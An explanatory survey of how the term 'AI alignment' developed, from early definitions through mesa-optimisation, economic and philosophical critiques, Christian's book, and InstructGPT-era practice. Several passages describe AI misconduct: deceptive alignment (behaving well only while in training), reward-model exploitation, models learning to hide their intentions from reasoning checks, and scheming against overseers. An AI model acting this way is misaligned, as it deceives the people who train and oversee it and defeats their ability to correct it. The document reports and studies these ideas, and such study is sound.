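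Leike and colleagues aimed only for enough alignment to be confident that new systems were more aligned than current ones. They hoped to achieve it by having a model learn a reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise that reward. They restricted the paper to one agent and one user, and left out whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine the preferences of several users, though they called both questions important.

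### Outer and inner alignment

In 2019 researchers supported by MIRI argued that a system may not pursue the correct objective even if its designers have written it down. Designers of a modern AI system choose an objective, and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that the trained system may itself search for actions that score highly on some objective, and that this objective need not be the one its designers chose.

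They call the objective used in training the base objective. They call the one inside the trained system the mesa-objective, from a Greek word that they took to be the opposite of "meta". These terms divide the alignment problem in two:

- The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.
- The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

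Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get identical scores, so training does not favour the door-seeking one. The designers then put the agent in a maze with a blue door and some red objects. If it learned to seek doors, it goes to the blue door, but if it learned to seek red things, it goes just as skilfully to a red object and scores 0. They call the red-seeking agent "pseudo-aligned" because its objective matched the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

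A case they call deceptive alignment is harder to detect. A system might understand the base objective but pursue it only because a low score would lead training to change the system's own objective. It would behave well in training and could stop once it judged that training was over.

The same Heathrow ticket could come from any of three assistants:

- The designers reward an assistant for booking the flight each customer wants, and it adopts that goal but doesn't know about the sister. Neither gap exists, so the assistant is aligned and merely ignorant.
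- The designers reward an assistant for booking the cheapest flight, because price is easier to measure than what people want. This is an outer failure.
- The designers reward an assistant for booking the wanted flight, but in training every customer wanted the cheapest one, and the assistant learned to seek low prices. This is an inner failure, of the same kind as the red doors.

To tell these assistants apart, an investigator would need to know what the designers rewarded and what each assistant had learned to seek. Each also needs a different fix. The ignorant assistant needs information about the sister, but that information would make no difference to the price-seeking ones.

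Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative. Under their definition, the problem of inner alignment arises only if the trained system is an optimiser, meaning that it searches through options for one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. They did not know how often training would produce optimisers, and they thought that many trained systems might be more like a bottle cap, which keeps water in without searching for ways to do it.

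"Risks from Learned Optimization" defined outer alignment as a match between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal, whereas Christiano had referred to what the operator wants and Leike and colleagues to the user's intentions. The programmers and the user can be different people. If an airline's programmers intended its flight-booking assistant to sell expensive tickets, the assistant could be aligned with them and of little use to the traveller.

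### Whether every technology is misaligned

By 2020 some researchers thought the phrase had become too broad to be useful. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued that under the usual account almost any technology would count as misaligned. Much of the paper is about cars, and Shashua headed Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems.

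Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first try to state the usual account precisely. They imagine a verifier that marks a sequence of events 1 if it is aligned with human interests and 0 if it is not. A reward function is aligned if every policy that scores close enough to the best possible produces sequences marked 1 with high enough probability. They read the existing literature as requiring that no policy with the top score ever lead to a catastrophe.

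Suppose a company deploys millions of safe, useful and comfortable self-driving cars. Professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. The verifier assigns the unrest a 0, so the cars' reward function is misaligned, even though the cars did exactly what a good designer would want. By the same reasoning, combustion engines and cattle are misaligned because they contribute to climate change.

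Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would restrict the alignment problem to "strategic" misalignment, in which a system changes the world in harmful ways while learning to raise its score. In their example, self-driving cars keep learning on the road and are rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and staying close to the speed limit. One day the cars all stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive up and down the motorway empty, because passengers would disrupt a perfect score. The researchers call harm that arises later from society's reaction to a system "agnostic" misalignment, and they do not consider it an AI alignment problem.

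The paper's formal version uses a simulator. A learner is non-strategic if it learns in the simulator and the policy it settles on is aligned there with high probability. A person can check this by watching random simulated runs. If more than 1% of runs were misaligned, the chance that 300 of them would all look fine would be less than 5%. This works only if people recognise misalignment when they see it, which they might not. In the paper's example, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy could gradually make them less intelligent, and nobody watching the conversations would notice.

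They also prove that systems which learn only from a fixed body of data are non-strategic. The proof relies on the verifier seeing only the data, which the system's answers do not change. It also assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Predictive policing breaks this assumption once the police retrain the model on arrests that its own forecasts helped to produce, so the theorem does not apply to one of the best-known harms from a proxy.

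The assistant's mistake would probably be agnostic. If it reliably got simulated travellers the flights they wanted, it passed its test, and the trouble with the real traveller came from something the simulator left out. The mistake would be strategic if the assistant had trained on real customers and learned to talk them into wanting cheap flights.

The objection is strong against the broad sense, since "good real-world outcomes" has no obvious boundary. It hardly affects Christiano's definition, because drivers can lose their jobs even when the cars are trying to do what their operators want.

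### How the name became institutional

The name spread even as researchers disagreed about its meaning. Christiano had followed Bostrom in calling the subject "AI control". He switched to "alignment" in 2017, after Bensinger objected to "control" in an email discussion with MIRI staff, and sometime between 2016 and 2018 he renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*. In his 2018 post he noted that "alignment" was slightly narrower because it leaves out measures such as locking a system in a secure box.

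Two days after Christiano published that post, Shah sent the first *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of research in the field, to himself and one test recipient. By the second issue it had 141 subscribers, and *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) counted 889. Shah estimated that all the researchers working on AI safety and strategy would account for only 100 to 200 of them. When he looked up 25 subscribers at random, six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the risk that AI might destroy humanity. People outside the original circle were therefore meeting the subject under the name "alignment".

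The Alignment Forum opened to the public in beta on 10 July 2018, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It replaced a site that MIRI had run for "agent foundations", its mathematical approach to the subject. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) explained that agent foundations was only one approach and that widening the site's scope seemed valuable. The new name referred to a problem instead of a method, so researchers with different methods could use the site without first agreeing on a definition. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) reported the full launch on 29 October, with introductory series meant to bring newcomers into the field.

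In April 2020 Wikipedia's editors replaced their term "motivation control" with "alignment". The older term was closer to Bostrom's vocabulary.

Russell used "alignment" less consistently than others who had adopted the word. In his talks he called for "provably beneficial" AI, and he subtitled his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

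## Economics, philosophy and a popular book, from 2018

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied research on contracts to the problem of wrong objectives in AI. Economists and legal scholars had studied a similar fault in contracts for decades and had come to regard it as normal rather than as a design error. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was the first author of the paper that defined alignment as a game with a shared reward, and Gillian Hadfield worked on law and economics at the University of Southern California.

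### Contracts with gaps

According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the alignment problem arises because the reward function that designers specify differs from the values of the designer, the user and anyone else the system affects. Christiano had considered only the operator.

An ideal contract would fully align the agent's incentives with the principal's aims by stating what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance, but people can hardly ever write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

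Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of the circumstance, and others because covering it would have cost more than it was worth. The parties may also leave out something they care about because no court could check it, or leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to let a judge decide. Designers of AI systems leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons. They can't foresee every situation, engineering time is expensive, and nobody knows how to train a system for some goals. They may also release a system with a rough reward function and plan to revise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

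If they are right, designers need to know how to choose a reward function that is bound to be incomplete. Economists have shown that it can help to reward the measurable part of a job less. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to spend time on test practice at the expense of creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary removes that incentive. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car can easily measure its speed but not how well it accommodates other drivers. A strong reward for speed may outweigh a weak and unreliable one for cooperation, so they may get a better car by rewarding speed less than they could. The courier firm was able to correct its score with a deduction only because speed is easy to measure.

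Economics also offers a possible way to tell whether a system is aligned. In a classic model of the job market, employers identify able applicants by asking for a qualification that less able applicants find too hard to get. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a machine's willingness to seek human input might similarly show whether it is aligned, since a person's correction lowers the machine's score, by its own measure, more when its goals are further from hers. They present the idea as speculative, and a machine could exploit the test by asking only about decisions on which it expects her to agree.

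### What fills the gaps between people

Incomplete contracts work because people can rely on law and custom to fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later encounters a vase of water in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will still walk around the vase.

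Suppose the mover earns £1 a box and can carry 40 boxes an hour by the direct route or 36 by going round the vase. Under the written contract, she would earn £4 an hour more by the direct route. But she expects that she would have to pay £30 for breaking the vase and might lose the job, so she goes round. The robot compares only the number of boxes, so it takes the direct route.

Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. The mover can work them out because she has a good idea of what a court would decide and what other people would think of her. She would also feel ashamed of breaking the vase. The terms vary with the circumstances. If injured people urgently need the medical equipment in the boxes, she should probably take the direct route and break the vase. The answer is less clear if those people consider the vase sacred and think breaking it will anger the gods.

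To do the same, a machine would have to predict whether a community would condemn an action and count that condemnation against the action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can learn to read norms as people do.

Since 2018, language models have learned from huge amounts of human writing, including many opinions about how people ought to behave. Even so, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that strong models still struggled to match human judgements on subtle moral questions. Their evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, so newer models may do better. Better prediction alone would not be enough, because a model could predict that people would object and still give their objection no weight.

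Relying on a community's norms is also risky, because communities sometimes condemn things that are not wrong. A machine that perfectly predicted and avoided its neighbours' disapproval would act on their prejudices too.

### Six things to align with

The gap between what people believe and what is right is central to the work of Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divided the alignment problem into a technical part, how to get values into a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to choose.

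Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part first and load whatever values people agree on later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. This resembles utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It may be hard to train a system that maximises a total to respect rights, which protect a person even when violating them would benefit many others. The engineers' choice of method may therefore favour some moral theories over others.

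Engineers can't avoid the normative part by having a machine learn from human behaviour either. They would still have to decide whose behaviour to use and whether to exclude people who behave badly. Even then, the machine would learn what people do, which may not be what they ought to do.

Gabriel lists six things a machine could align with, and they can conflict even over a small request. Suppose a man tells an assistant, "Order the cheapest pizza." He has these options:

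- The pizza with the lowest menu price costs £5, but delivery from across the city adds £12.
- The cheapest pizza including delivery costs £9.
- His usual restaurant sells a pizza with double cheese for £14. On most Fridays he asks for the cheapest pizza and then changes the order to this one. He doesn't know that the restaurant has just failed a hygiene inspection.
- Another restaurant sells the same pizza for £15, but it pays its riders less than the legal minimum.
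- A third restaurant pays its riders properly and charges £16.
- He could also have a low-salt meal. His doctor has told him to eat less salt, and he has decided to ignore her.

| Target | What the assistant does | Its order | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the man tells it to do | The £5 pizza, for £17 in all | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose of a request |
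| Expressed intentions | What he means it to do | The £9 pizza | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | The £14 pizza | People choose things that harm them, and those who have had little may ask for little |
| Informed or ideal preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | The £15 pizza | A rational, well-informed person can still want to do harm |
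| Interests | What is objectively best for him | The low-salt meal | What is good for him may wrong someone else |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Perhaps the £16 pizza | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

The last order depends on which values the machine uses. John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they wish unless they harm others would allow the man his salt, but not if getting it harmed the riders. Someone who cared more about his health would order differently. Gabriel favours values as the target partly because a principle like Mill's can allow for the man's own wishes while protecting other people.

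Earlier definitions correspond to different items on this list. Leike and colleagues chose the user's intentions, and Gabriel treats the game with a shared reward as an example of aligning with revealed preferences. Christiano's phrase "what H wants" could mean the £9 pizza, the £14 one or the £15 one. Observing the man for longer might not show which he wants, because many explanations fit the same behaviour. He may order the cheese because he likes it or for his daughter, who visits on Fridays.

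Later researchers used the list. It appears as a table in *Position* (2024), which is about alignment between people and AI in both directions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences were not enough. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel defined values, another possible target, too vaguely for anyone to put into practice. It proposes defining them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Researchers can then ask people about choices they have actually made.

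### Who chooses the values

Gabriel answers the question of who decides by starting from the fact that reasonable people disagree. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else of it, and that building it into powerful machines would impose it on them. He concludes that the problem is "political not metaphysical" and that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

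One way is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found agreement on five principles, including transparency and privacy. But the documents differed on what the principles meant, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

Another way is John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Gabriel suggests that they might want AI to do the most for those who have the least. On a strict version of this principle, an AI system would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned, so a flight-booking assistant that served its customers perfectly might not qualify.

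People could also vote on the principles, but social choice theorists have proved that every consistent rule for combining their rankings violates at least one of a few mild conditions. Gabriel recommends further work on all of these methods and does not claim that any is ready to use.

### The case against preferences

Gabriel had objected to relying on preferences alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues went further and questioned whether even informed preferences should be the basic target. One of their reasons is that people cannot always rank their options. A woman choosing between nursing and music may prefer neither. If the two were tied, an extra £100 a year for nursing would settle the choice, but she may still be unable to decide. A utility function gives every option a number, so it must treat one career as better or the two as equal.

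Preferences also change as people learn, reflect and take on the norms of those around them. A system that serves only a person's current preferences may steer her towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If it is also meant to serve her past and future preferences, its designers have to decide how much weight each deserves.

Combining the preferences of several people adds another difficulty. In a common training method, raters compare a language model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they favour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that this is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. With two points for each first place and one for each second, B beats A by 7 points to 6, although most of the raters put A first. The raters did not choose this rule, but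 it affects whose preferences count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters in this training are applying a standard rather than expressing their own preferences, since they judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. They propose aligning each system with the standard for its role. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, and everyone with a stake should help decide what that means. In the pizza case, a good assistant would probably mention the failed inspection and the riders' pay, and then let the man choose.

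This target is narrower than Gabriel's, and they chose it because they could not see how to put "what it morally ought to do" into practice. They describe their paper as a research agenda and do not claim to have settled the argument. People may still disagree about the role. For example, the company behind a food-ordering app might think a good assistant recommends the more expensive pizza.

### LaCroix's structural definition

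The philosopher Travis LaCroix raised a different objection, that the usual definitions do not explain when the problem arises. He drew on the principal-agent problem to explain this. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), he used "value-alignment problem" as a general name for the principal-agent problem, including between people with no machine involved, such as a customer and a grocer or a car owner and a mechanic.

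LaCroix (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, gives what he calls a structural definition of the problem. On this definition, the problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and either its objective differs from the person's or one side has information that the other lacks. He also asks for whom a system is aligned, so he sorts cases along three axes, which he calls objectives, information and principals.

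Because this describes a class of problems that can occur to a greater or lesser degree, LaCroix considers it a category mistake to talk of "solving" the alignment problem. His hypothesis about how the axes interact is that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is a relatively easy case because its goal is precise and few people are directly involved. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to align because it has to serve people with conflicting aims.

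Nyrup (2026) reviewed the book in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* and accepted the part about objectives, because it replaces loose talk of "values" with proxies that people can examine. Nyrup was less convinced by the comparison with economics, because a human agent usually knows more about her own work than her principal does, but an AI system may have no information about its own behaviour.

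Nyrup's main objection is that LaCroix includes harm to people who have nothing to do with the system. A child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips never delegated a task to an AI system, and Nyrup thinks this exclusion is a core part of the injustice. Nyrup would reserve "the value alignment problem" for mistaken objectives and treat it as one part of a larger class. That seems better than LaCroix's usage. LaCroix could still condemn the child's death under another name, whereas calling it misalignment suggests that a better objective function might have saved her.

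### Christian's book

General readers could meet the phrase on the cover of a book published in October 2020, *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020). Brian Christian had studied computer science and philosophy, and he interviewed many researchers for the book. Its three parts are:

- "Prophecy", on systems that classify and predict. It includes COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the investigation of it by Julia Angwin of the news organisation ProPublica.
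- "Agency", on how animals and machines learn from rewards, and on curiosity as a substitute for them.
- "Normativity", on how machines might learn what people want by imitating them or by inferring their goals, and on the moral questions this raises.

According to the description on Christian's website, risks emerge when the systems we try to teach "will not, in the end, do what we want or what we expect", and researchers call this the alignment problem. The words "or what we expect" make this broader than most researchers' definitions, because they include cases where a system does what its owner wants in an unexpected way, such as a chess program winning with a move nobody expected. The description also does not specify who "we" are, which matters a good deal when a court uses software to judge a defendant.

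Christian deliberately put biased sentencing tools and the risks of advanced AI under one name. When he began the book in 2016, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had warned of long-term dangers and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* of harmful uses of data. He thought people concerned with either problem were trying to get machine-learning systems to do what people want, whether the system was a six-parameter formula for parole or a language model with 100 billion parameters. In a podcast interview, *#92* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he recalled that the people he talked to were split about evenly on this, but he believed that more had since come to agree with him.

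Others also joined the two subjects. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already called fairness and bias alignment problems in 2018, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) has the subtitle "From Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety". There is good reason to join them where both kinds of system pursue a faulty proxy, such as arrests in place of crimes.

The comparison is less helpful when people disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose a tool assesses 100 defendants from each of two groups, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second reoffend. The tool flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, since 60% of those flagged reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of the reoffenders in each. But it wrongly flags 40% of the people who do not reoffend in the first group (20 of 50) and only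 10% in the second (8 of 80).

With reoffending rates this different, the designers cannot make all three percentages equal across the groups unless the tool flags nobody wrongly or catches no reoffenders. They have to decide which kind of equality matters most, which is a trade-off between objectives. A machine that pursues a goal its makers never intended is a different problem, and solving one may not help solve the other.

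Reviewers liked the book. Christian's website quotes praise from *Nature* ("meticulously researched and superbly written") and *The Wall Street Journal* ("nuanced and captivating"), though an author's website is unlikely to quote negative reviews. O'Neil praised its account of researchers who work on fairness, including the philosophical difficulties they face. The disagreement among the people Christian spoke to is more informative than the praise.

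The book won a science communication award from the US National Academies in 2022, and *The New York Times* put it first in a list of the five best books on AI in 2024. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, named it among the books that had inspired him in 2021. The University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped page *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* lists it as a resource. These are signs of prominent readers, but they don't show how many copies the book sold or how many courses assign it. Some of its readers worked in fields far from AI, including mining research.

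## Language models and company use, 2021 to 2026

When Christian's book came out in October 2020, alignment was still mostly a subject for research papers. Within two years, companies were training products to be aligned and publishing measurements of how well this worked. Language models made this possible. These models learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and anyone can test one by typing a question. Earlier researchers had mostly written about very capable machines that did not yet exist, but companies with language models had general-purpose systems they could examine and customers who wanted those systems to follow instructions.

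### Helpful, honest and harmless

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure, and doesn't pretend to have abilities it lacks, such as booking flights. A harmless one avoids insulting people and politely refuses to help build a bomb.

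They argued that such a broad definition makes alignment easier to measure, because an examiner can ask the assistant anything and see where it falls short. Their test gave a model pairs of responses and counted how often it favoured the better one. The simplest way they found to raise the score was to put 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant before the real one. The assistant never refused a dangerous request in these examples, but models given them often avoided harmful behaviour anyway.

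An appendix describes alignment more abstractly, as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same order. An assistant that wants only what its user wants is fully aligned with her, even if it acts against her wishes because it is mistaken about them. The assistant that booked Heathrow because it didn't know about the traveller's sister would therefore still be aligned, as it would under Christiano's definition. But the test could only score responses, so it could not be used to distinguish an assistant with the right aims from one that had learned which responses score well.

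Askell and colleagues left open whether the assistant should be aligned with its users, its developers or humanity, and whether preferences or well-being should count. They thought a single system very likely could not be fully aligned with two different people, since helping one may harm the other. They wrote that whoever deploys a system has to take responsibility for how alignment is defined and how far the system achieves it. In practice, this leaves the company that sells the assistant to define alignment.

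They also considered a fourth quality, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. This is close to MIRI's "corrigible". The other words partly cover this quality, because an assistant that lacked it would be less helpful and more harmful. But they thought failures of this kind might deserve special attention, and called "handleable" a good candidate for a fourth word. MIRI, by contrast, had treated corrigibility as one of its main problems.

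In 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* described "helpful, honest and harmless" as one of the most influential frameworks for AI assistants. It interpreted the framework's underlying aim as serving human interests, the fifth target on Gabriel's list. On this reading, honesty matters in a chatbot mainly because it makes the chatbot more useful and less likely to do harm.

### How raters trained InstructGPT

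OpenAI had a more immediate problem with GPT-3, a language model that it offered to customers. The model had learned to continue text from the internet, not to do what customers asked. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories, as a web page of writing exercises might.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore called the objective of predicting the next word "misaligned". In the terms of "Risks from Learned Optimization", this is an outer failure, since the training objective differs from what people want. They hired about 40 contractors to help correct it, and trained the new models, called InstructGPT, in three steps:

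1. Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. For another 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A separate reward model learned to predict their choices. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs for it to learn from.
3. The model from the first step practised on 31,000 requests and learned to give answers that the reward model scored highly. A penalty discouraged it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because a model that chases a high score too hard can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

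The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and estimates the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 50% if the two numbers are equal and about 73% if A scores one point more than B. Training adjusts the numbers to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The result is an objective function for something nobody could write down directly, but it is still a proxy, because it predicts what a rater would choose, and the rater is guessing what a customer wanted.

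Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 was given a few worked examples. Most of the test requests came from people using early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on requests written for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

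Christiano and Leike both co-wrote "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022). The paper adopts the definition from Leike's 2018 paper, that a system should act in accordance with its user's intentions, and uses "helpful, honest, and harmless" to make this practical. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction and whether it contained violence, so failures of alignment could be counted. On tasks where the model had to stick to the text it was given, the paper's model, InstructGPT, made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

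Ouyang and colleagues needed observable substitutes for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. They could not compare what a model wrote with what it believed, so they measured truthfulness instead of honesty. They first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how someone might use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. They measured helpfulness by which answer raters preferred. A rater who reads "Book me a Friday flight to London" doesn't know which airport suits the traveller, so she might give full marks to an unsuitable Heathrow booking.

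The substitutes had side effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed several things it might depend on. The researchers suspected that they had caused this by telling raters to reward humility, and that the reward model had therefore learned to give hedging high scores.

The researchers also knowingly trained for something slightly different from what they wanted. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final tests they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers said they really cared about. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but many more when told to be toxic. It showed no clear improvement on tests of bias. Toxic answers given on request match the user's intentions,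 so these answers meet one half of the paper's definition but fail the other.

### Whose preferences, and at what price

Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT was aligned with the preferences of a particular group of people, not with "human values" in general. The contractors who supplied these preferences were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had passed a screening test, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so most disagreements went unrecorded.

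The preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers also affected the results. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Customers chose what to ask the model, and the waiting list for early customers had started with OpenAI employees. A customer's interests may also differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a firm might want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, much as YouTube wanted viewing time. The paper concluded that nobody could train a system to match everyone's preferences at once.

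The last stage of training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 units of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers inferred that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was better value than building a larger model. They used the phrase "alignment tax" for any loss of performance on other tasks caused by alignment training, and they worried that if the loss were large, people would choose the unaligned model.

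Anthropic's researchers also tested whether alignment training reduced performance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they had crowdworkers choose between pairs of responses, some while asking for help and others while trying to provoke bad behaviour. A model trained only to be helpful was far easier to provoke. A model trained to be both helpful and harmless was still very helpful and did much less harm. The researchers argued that developers could add specialised skills without reducing alignment or performance.

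None of this requires the assistant to want anything. Someone who uses "alignment" in Christiano's sense could accept every figure in both papers and still ask what the models were trying to do. The figures measured how the models answered, which was a more pressing concern for a company selling a chatbot, since customers judge a chatbot by its answers.

### A survey with four principles

By 2023 the field was large enough to need literature surveys, which required a definition of it. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) define the field's aim as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". They add that alignment concerns a system's goals more than its abilities. Their definition includes both intentions and values, two of Gabriel's targets, although these conflict whenever someone intends to do wrong.

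Ji and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted definition. They describe an aligned system by four principles, abbreviated to RICE:

- Robustness: it works reliably in unfamiliar conditions and when people try to make it fail.
- Interpretability: people can understand how it reaches its decisions.
- Controllability: people can direct it and step in when they need to.
- Ethicality: it respects the norms and values of society.

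The survey treats "helpful, honest, and harmless" as too narrow, and its four principles include controllability, the quality that Anthropic's researchers had left off their list. But not all four principles describe a match between a system and what people want. Interpretability, for example, makes a mismatch easier to find but does not remove it. The courier firm could have understood every step of its scheduler's calculations and still had vans speeding past schools. The survey allows for this by calling the principles intermediate objectives in the service of alignment.

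Its scope is also much wider than that of the early definitions. It defines "forward alignment" as training a system to meet requirements, and "backward alignment" as checking the result, revising the requirements and governing how people use the system. Backward alignment therefore includes audits, laws and international agreements. Christiano had worried that a broad definition would cover nearly all AI research, and this one also covers a good deal of public policy.

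The survey has difficulty classifying malicious use. It says that such use might not be a failure of alignment, because a system that helps a terrorist as he asks is aligned with its user. It then describes such a system as aligned with a person of bad intent but not with universally held values. Its section on the boundaries of alignment ends by saying that alignment and AI safety have become more intertwined and that the boundary between them is blurring. This accurately reports how researchers use the words, but it gives readers no way to tell which problems fall outside alignment.

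Other papers give only a passing definition. Among those that Jha and colleagues collected in 2026, one refers to the goals and values that a system's designers have in mind, another to the norms of an application's user community, and a third to "human values". A company could meet the first definition without meeting the other two.

### Three ideals that compete

Jha and colleagues argue that such definitions differ both in what has to be aligned and in what it has to match. They find three ideals behind the phrase, which differ from one another on both points. The last column of the table adds the earlier definition closest to each ideal.

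| Ideal | What is aligned | With what | Closest earlier definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | Leike and colleagues: behaviour that matches the user's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in use, with their social setting | A standard outside the system, such as fairness | Yudkowsky's good real-world outcomes, applied to present systems |
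| Takeover avoidance | The goal that a future, very capable system optimises for | Any goal that does not lead to a takeover | Soares and Fallenstein: reliably pursuing beneficial goals |

They place InstructGPT under task reliability. They define a system as misaligned with this ideal if its output falls short of the most competent output in any respect. A chess program that misses a winning move would therefore be misaligned, although Christiano would only call it a weak player.

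Social judiciousness depends on what happens when people use a system, so examining the software alone isn't enough. Jha and colleagues discuss face-recognition programs that researchers had found to be racially biased. IBM, which made one of them, had also tested face recognition with the New York police. If the harm comes from mistakes about darker-skinned people, more representative training photographs should reduce it. If it comes from how the police use the software, greater accuracy could make it worse. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to say which source of harm they mean, because each needs a different remedy.

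To show that the ideals compete, Jha and colleagues first separate harm that a system does because it is incompetent from harm that it does because it is competent at the wrong thing. Researchers who worry about the first kind want more capable systems, and those who fear a takeover may not. Jha and colleagues also distinguish "positive alignment", having the properties people want, from "negative alignment", lacking those they don't want. The two may be logically equivalent, but developers can test whether a model solves a mathematics problem much more easily than they can test for everything it should never do. Jha and colleagues use two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o4-mini, to illustrate how a gain on mathematics tests can come with a loss elsewhere, since both made up facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5. They also cite OpenAI's finding that training a model not to write down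 objectionable reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions, which looks like success to anyone who checks only what the model writes.

Jha and colleagues draw their evidence that researchers disagree about what is being aligned mostly from the definitions themselves. They also cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety mostly cite work from their own side. This shows that there are two communities but, as Jha and colleagues point out, not that their aims conflict. They suggest measuring conflict directly, for example by finding out how often a method that stops a model from making up facts also makes it better at scheming against its overseers.

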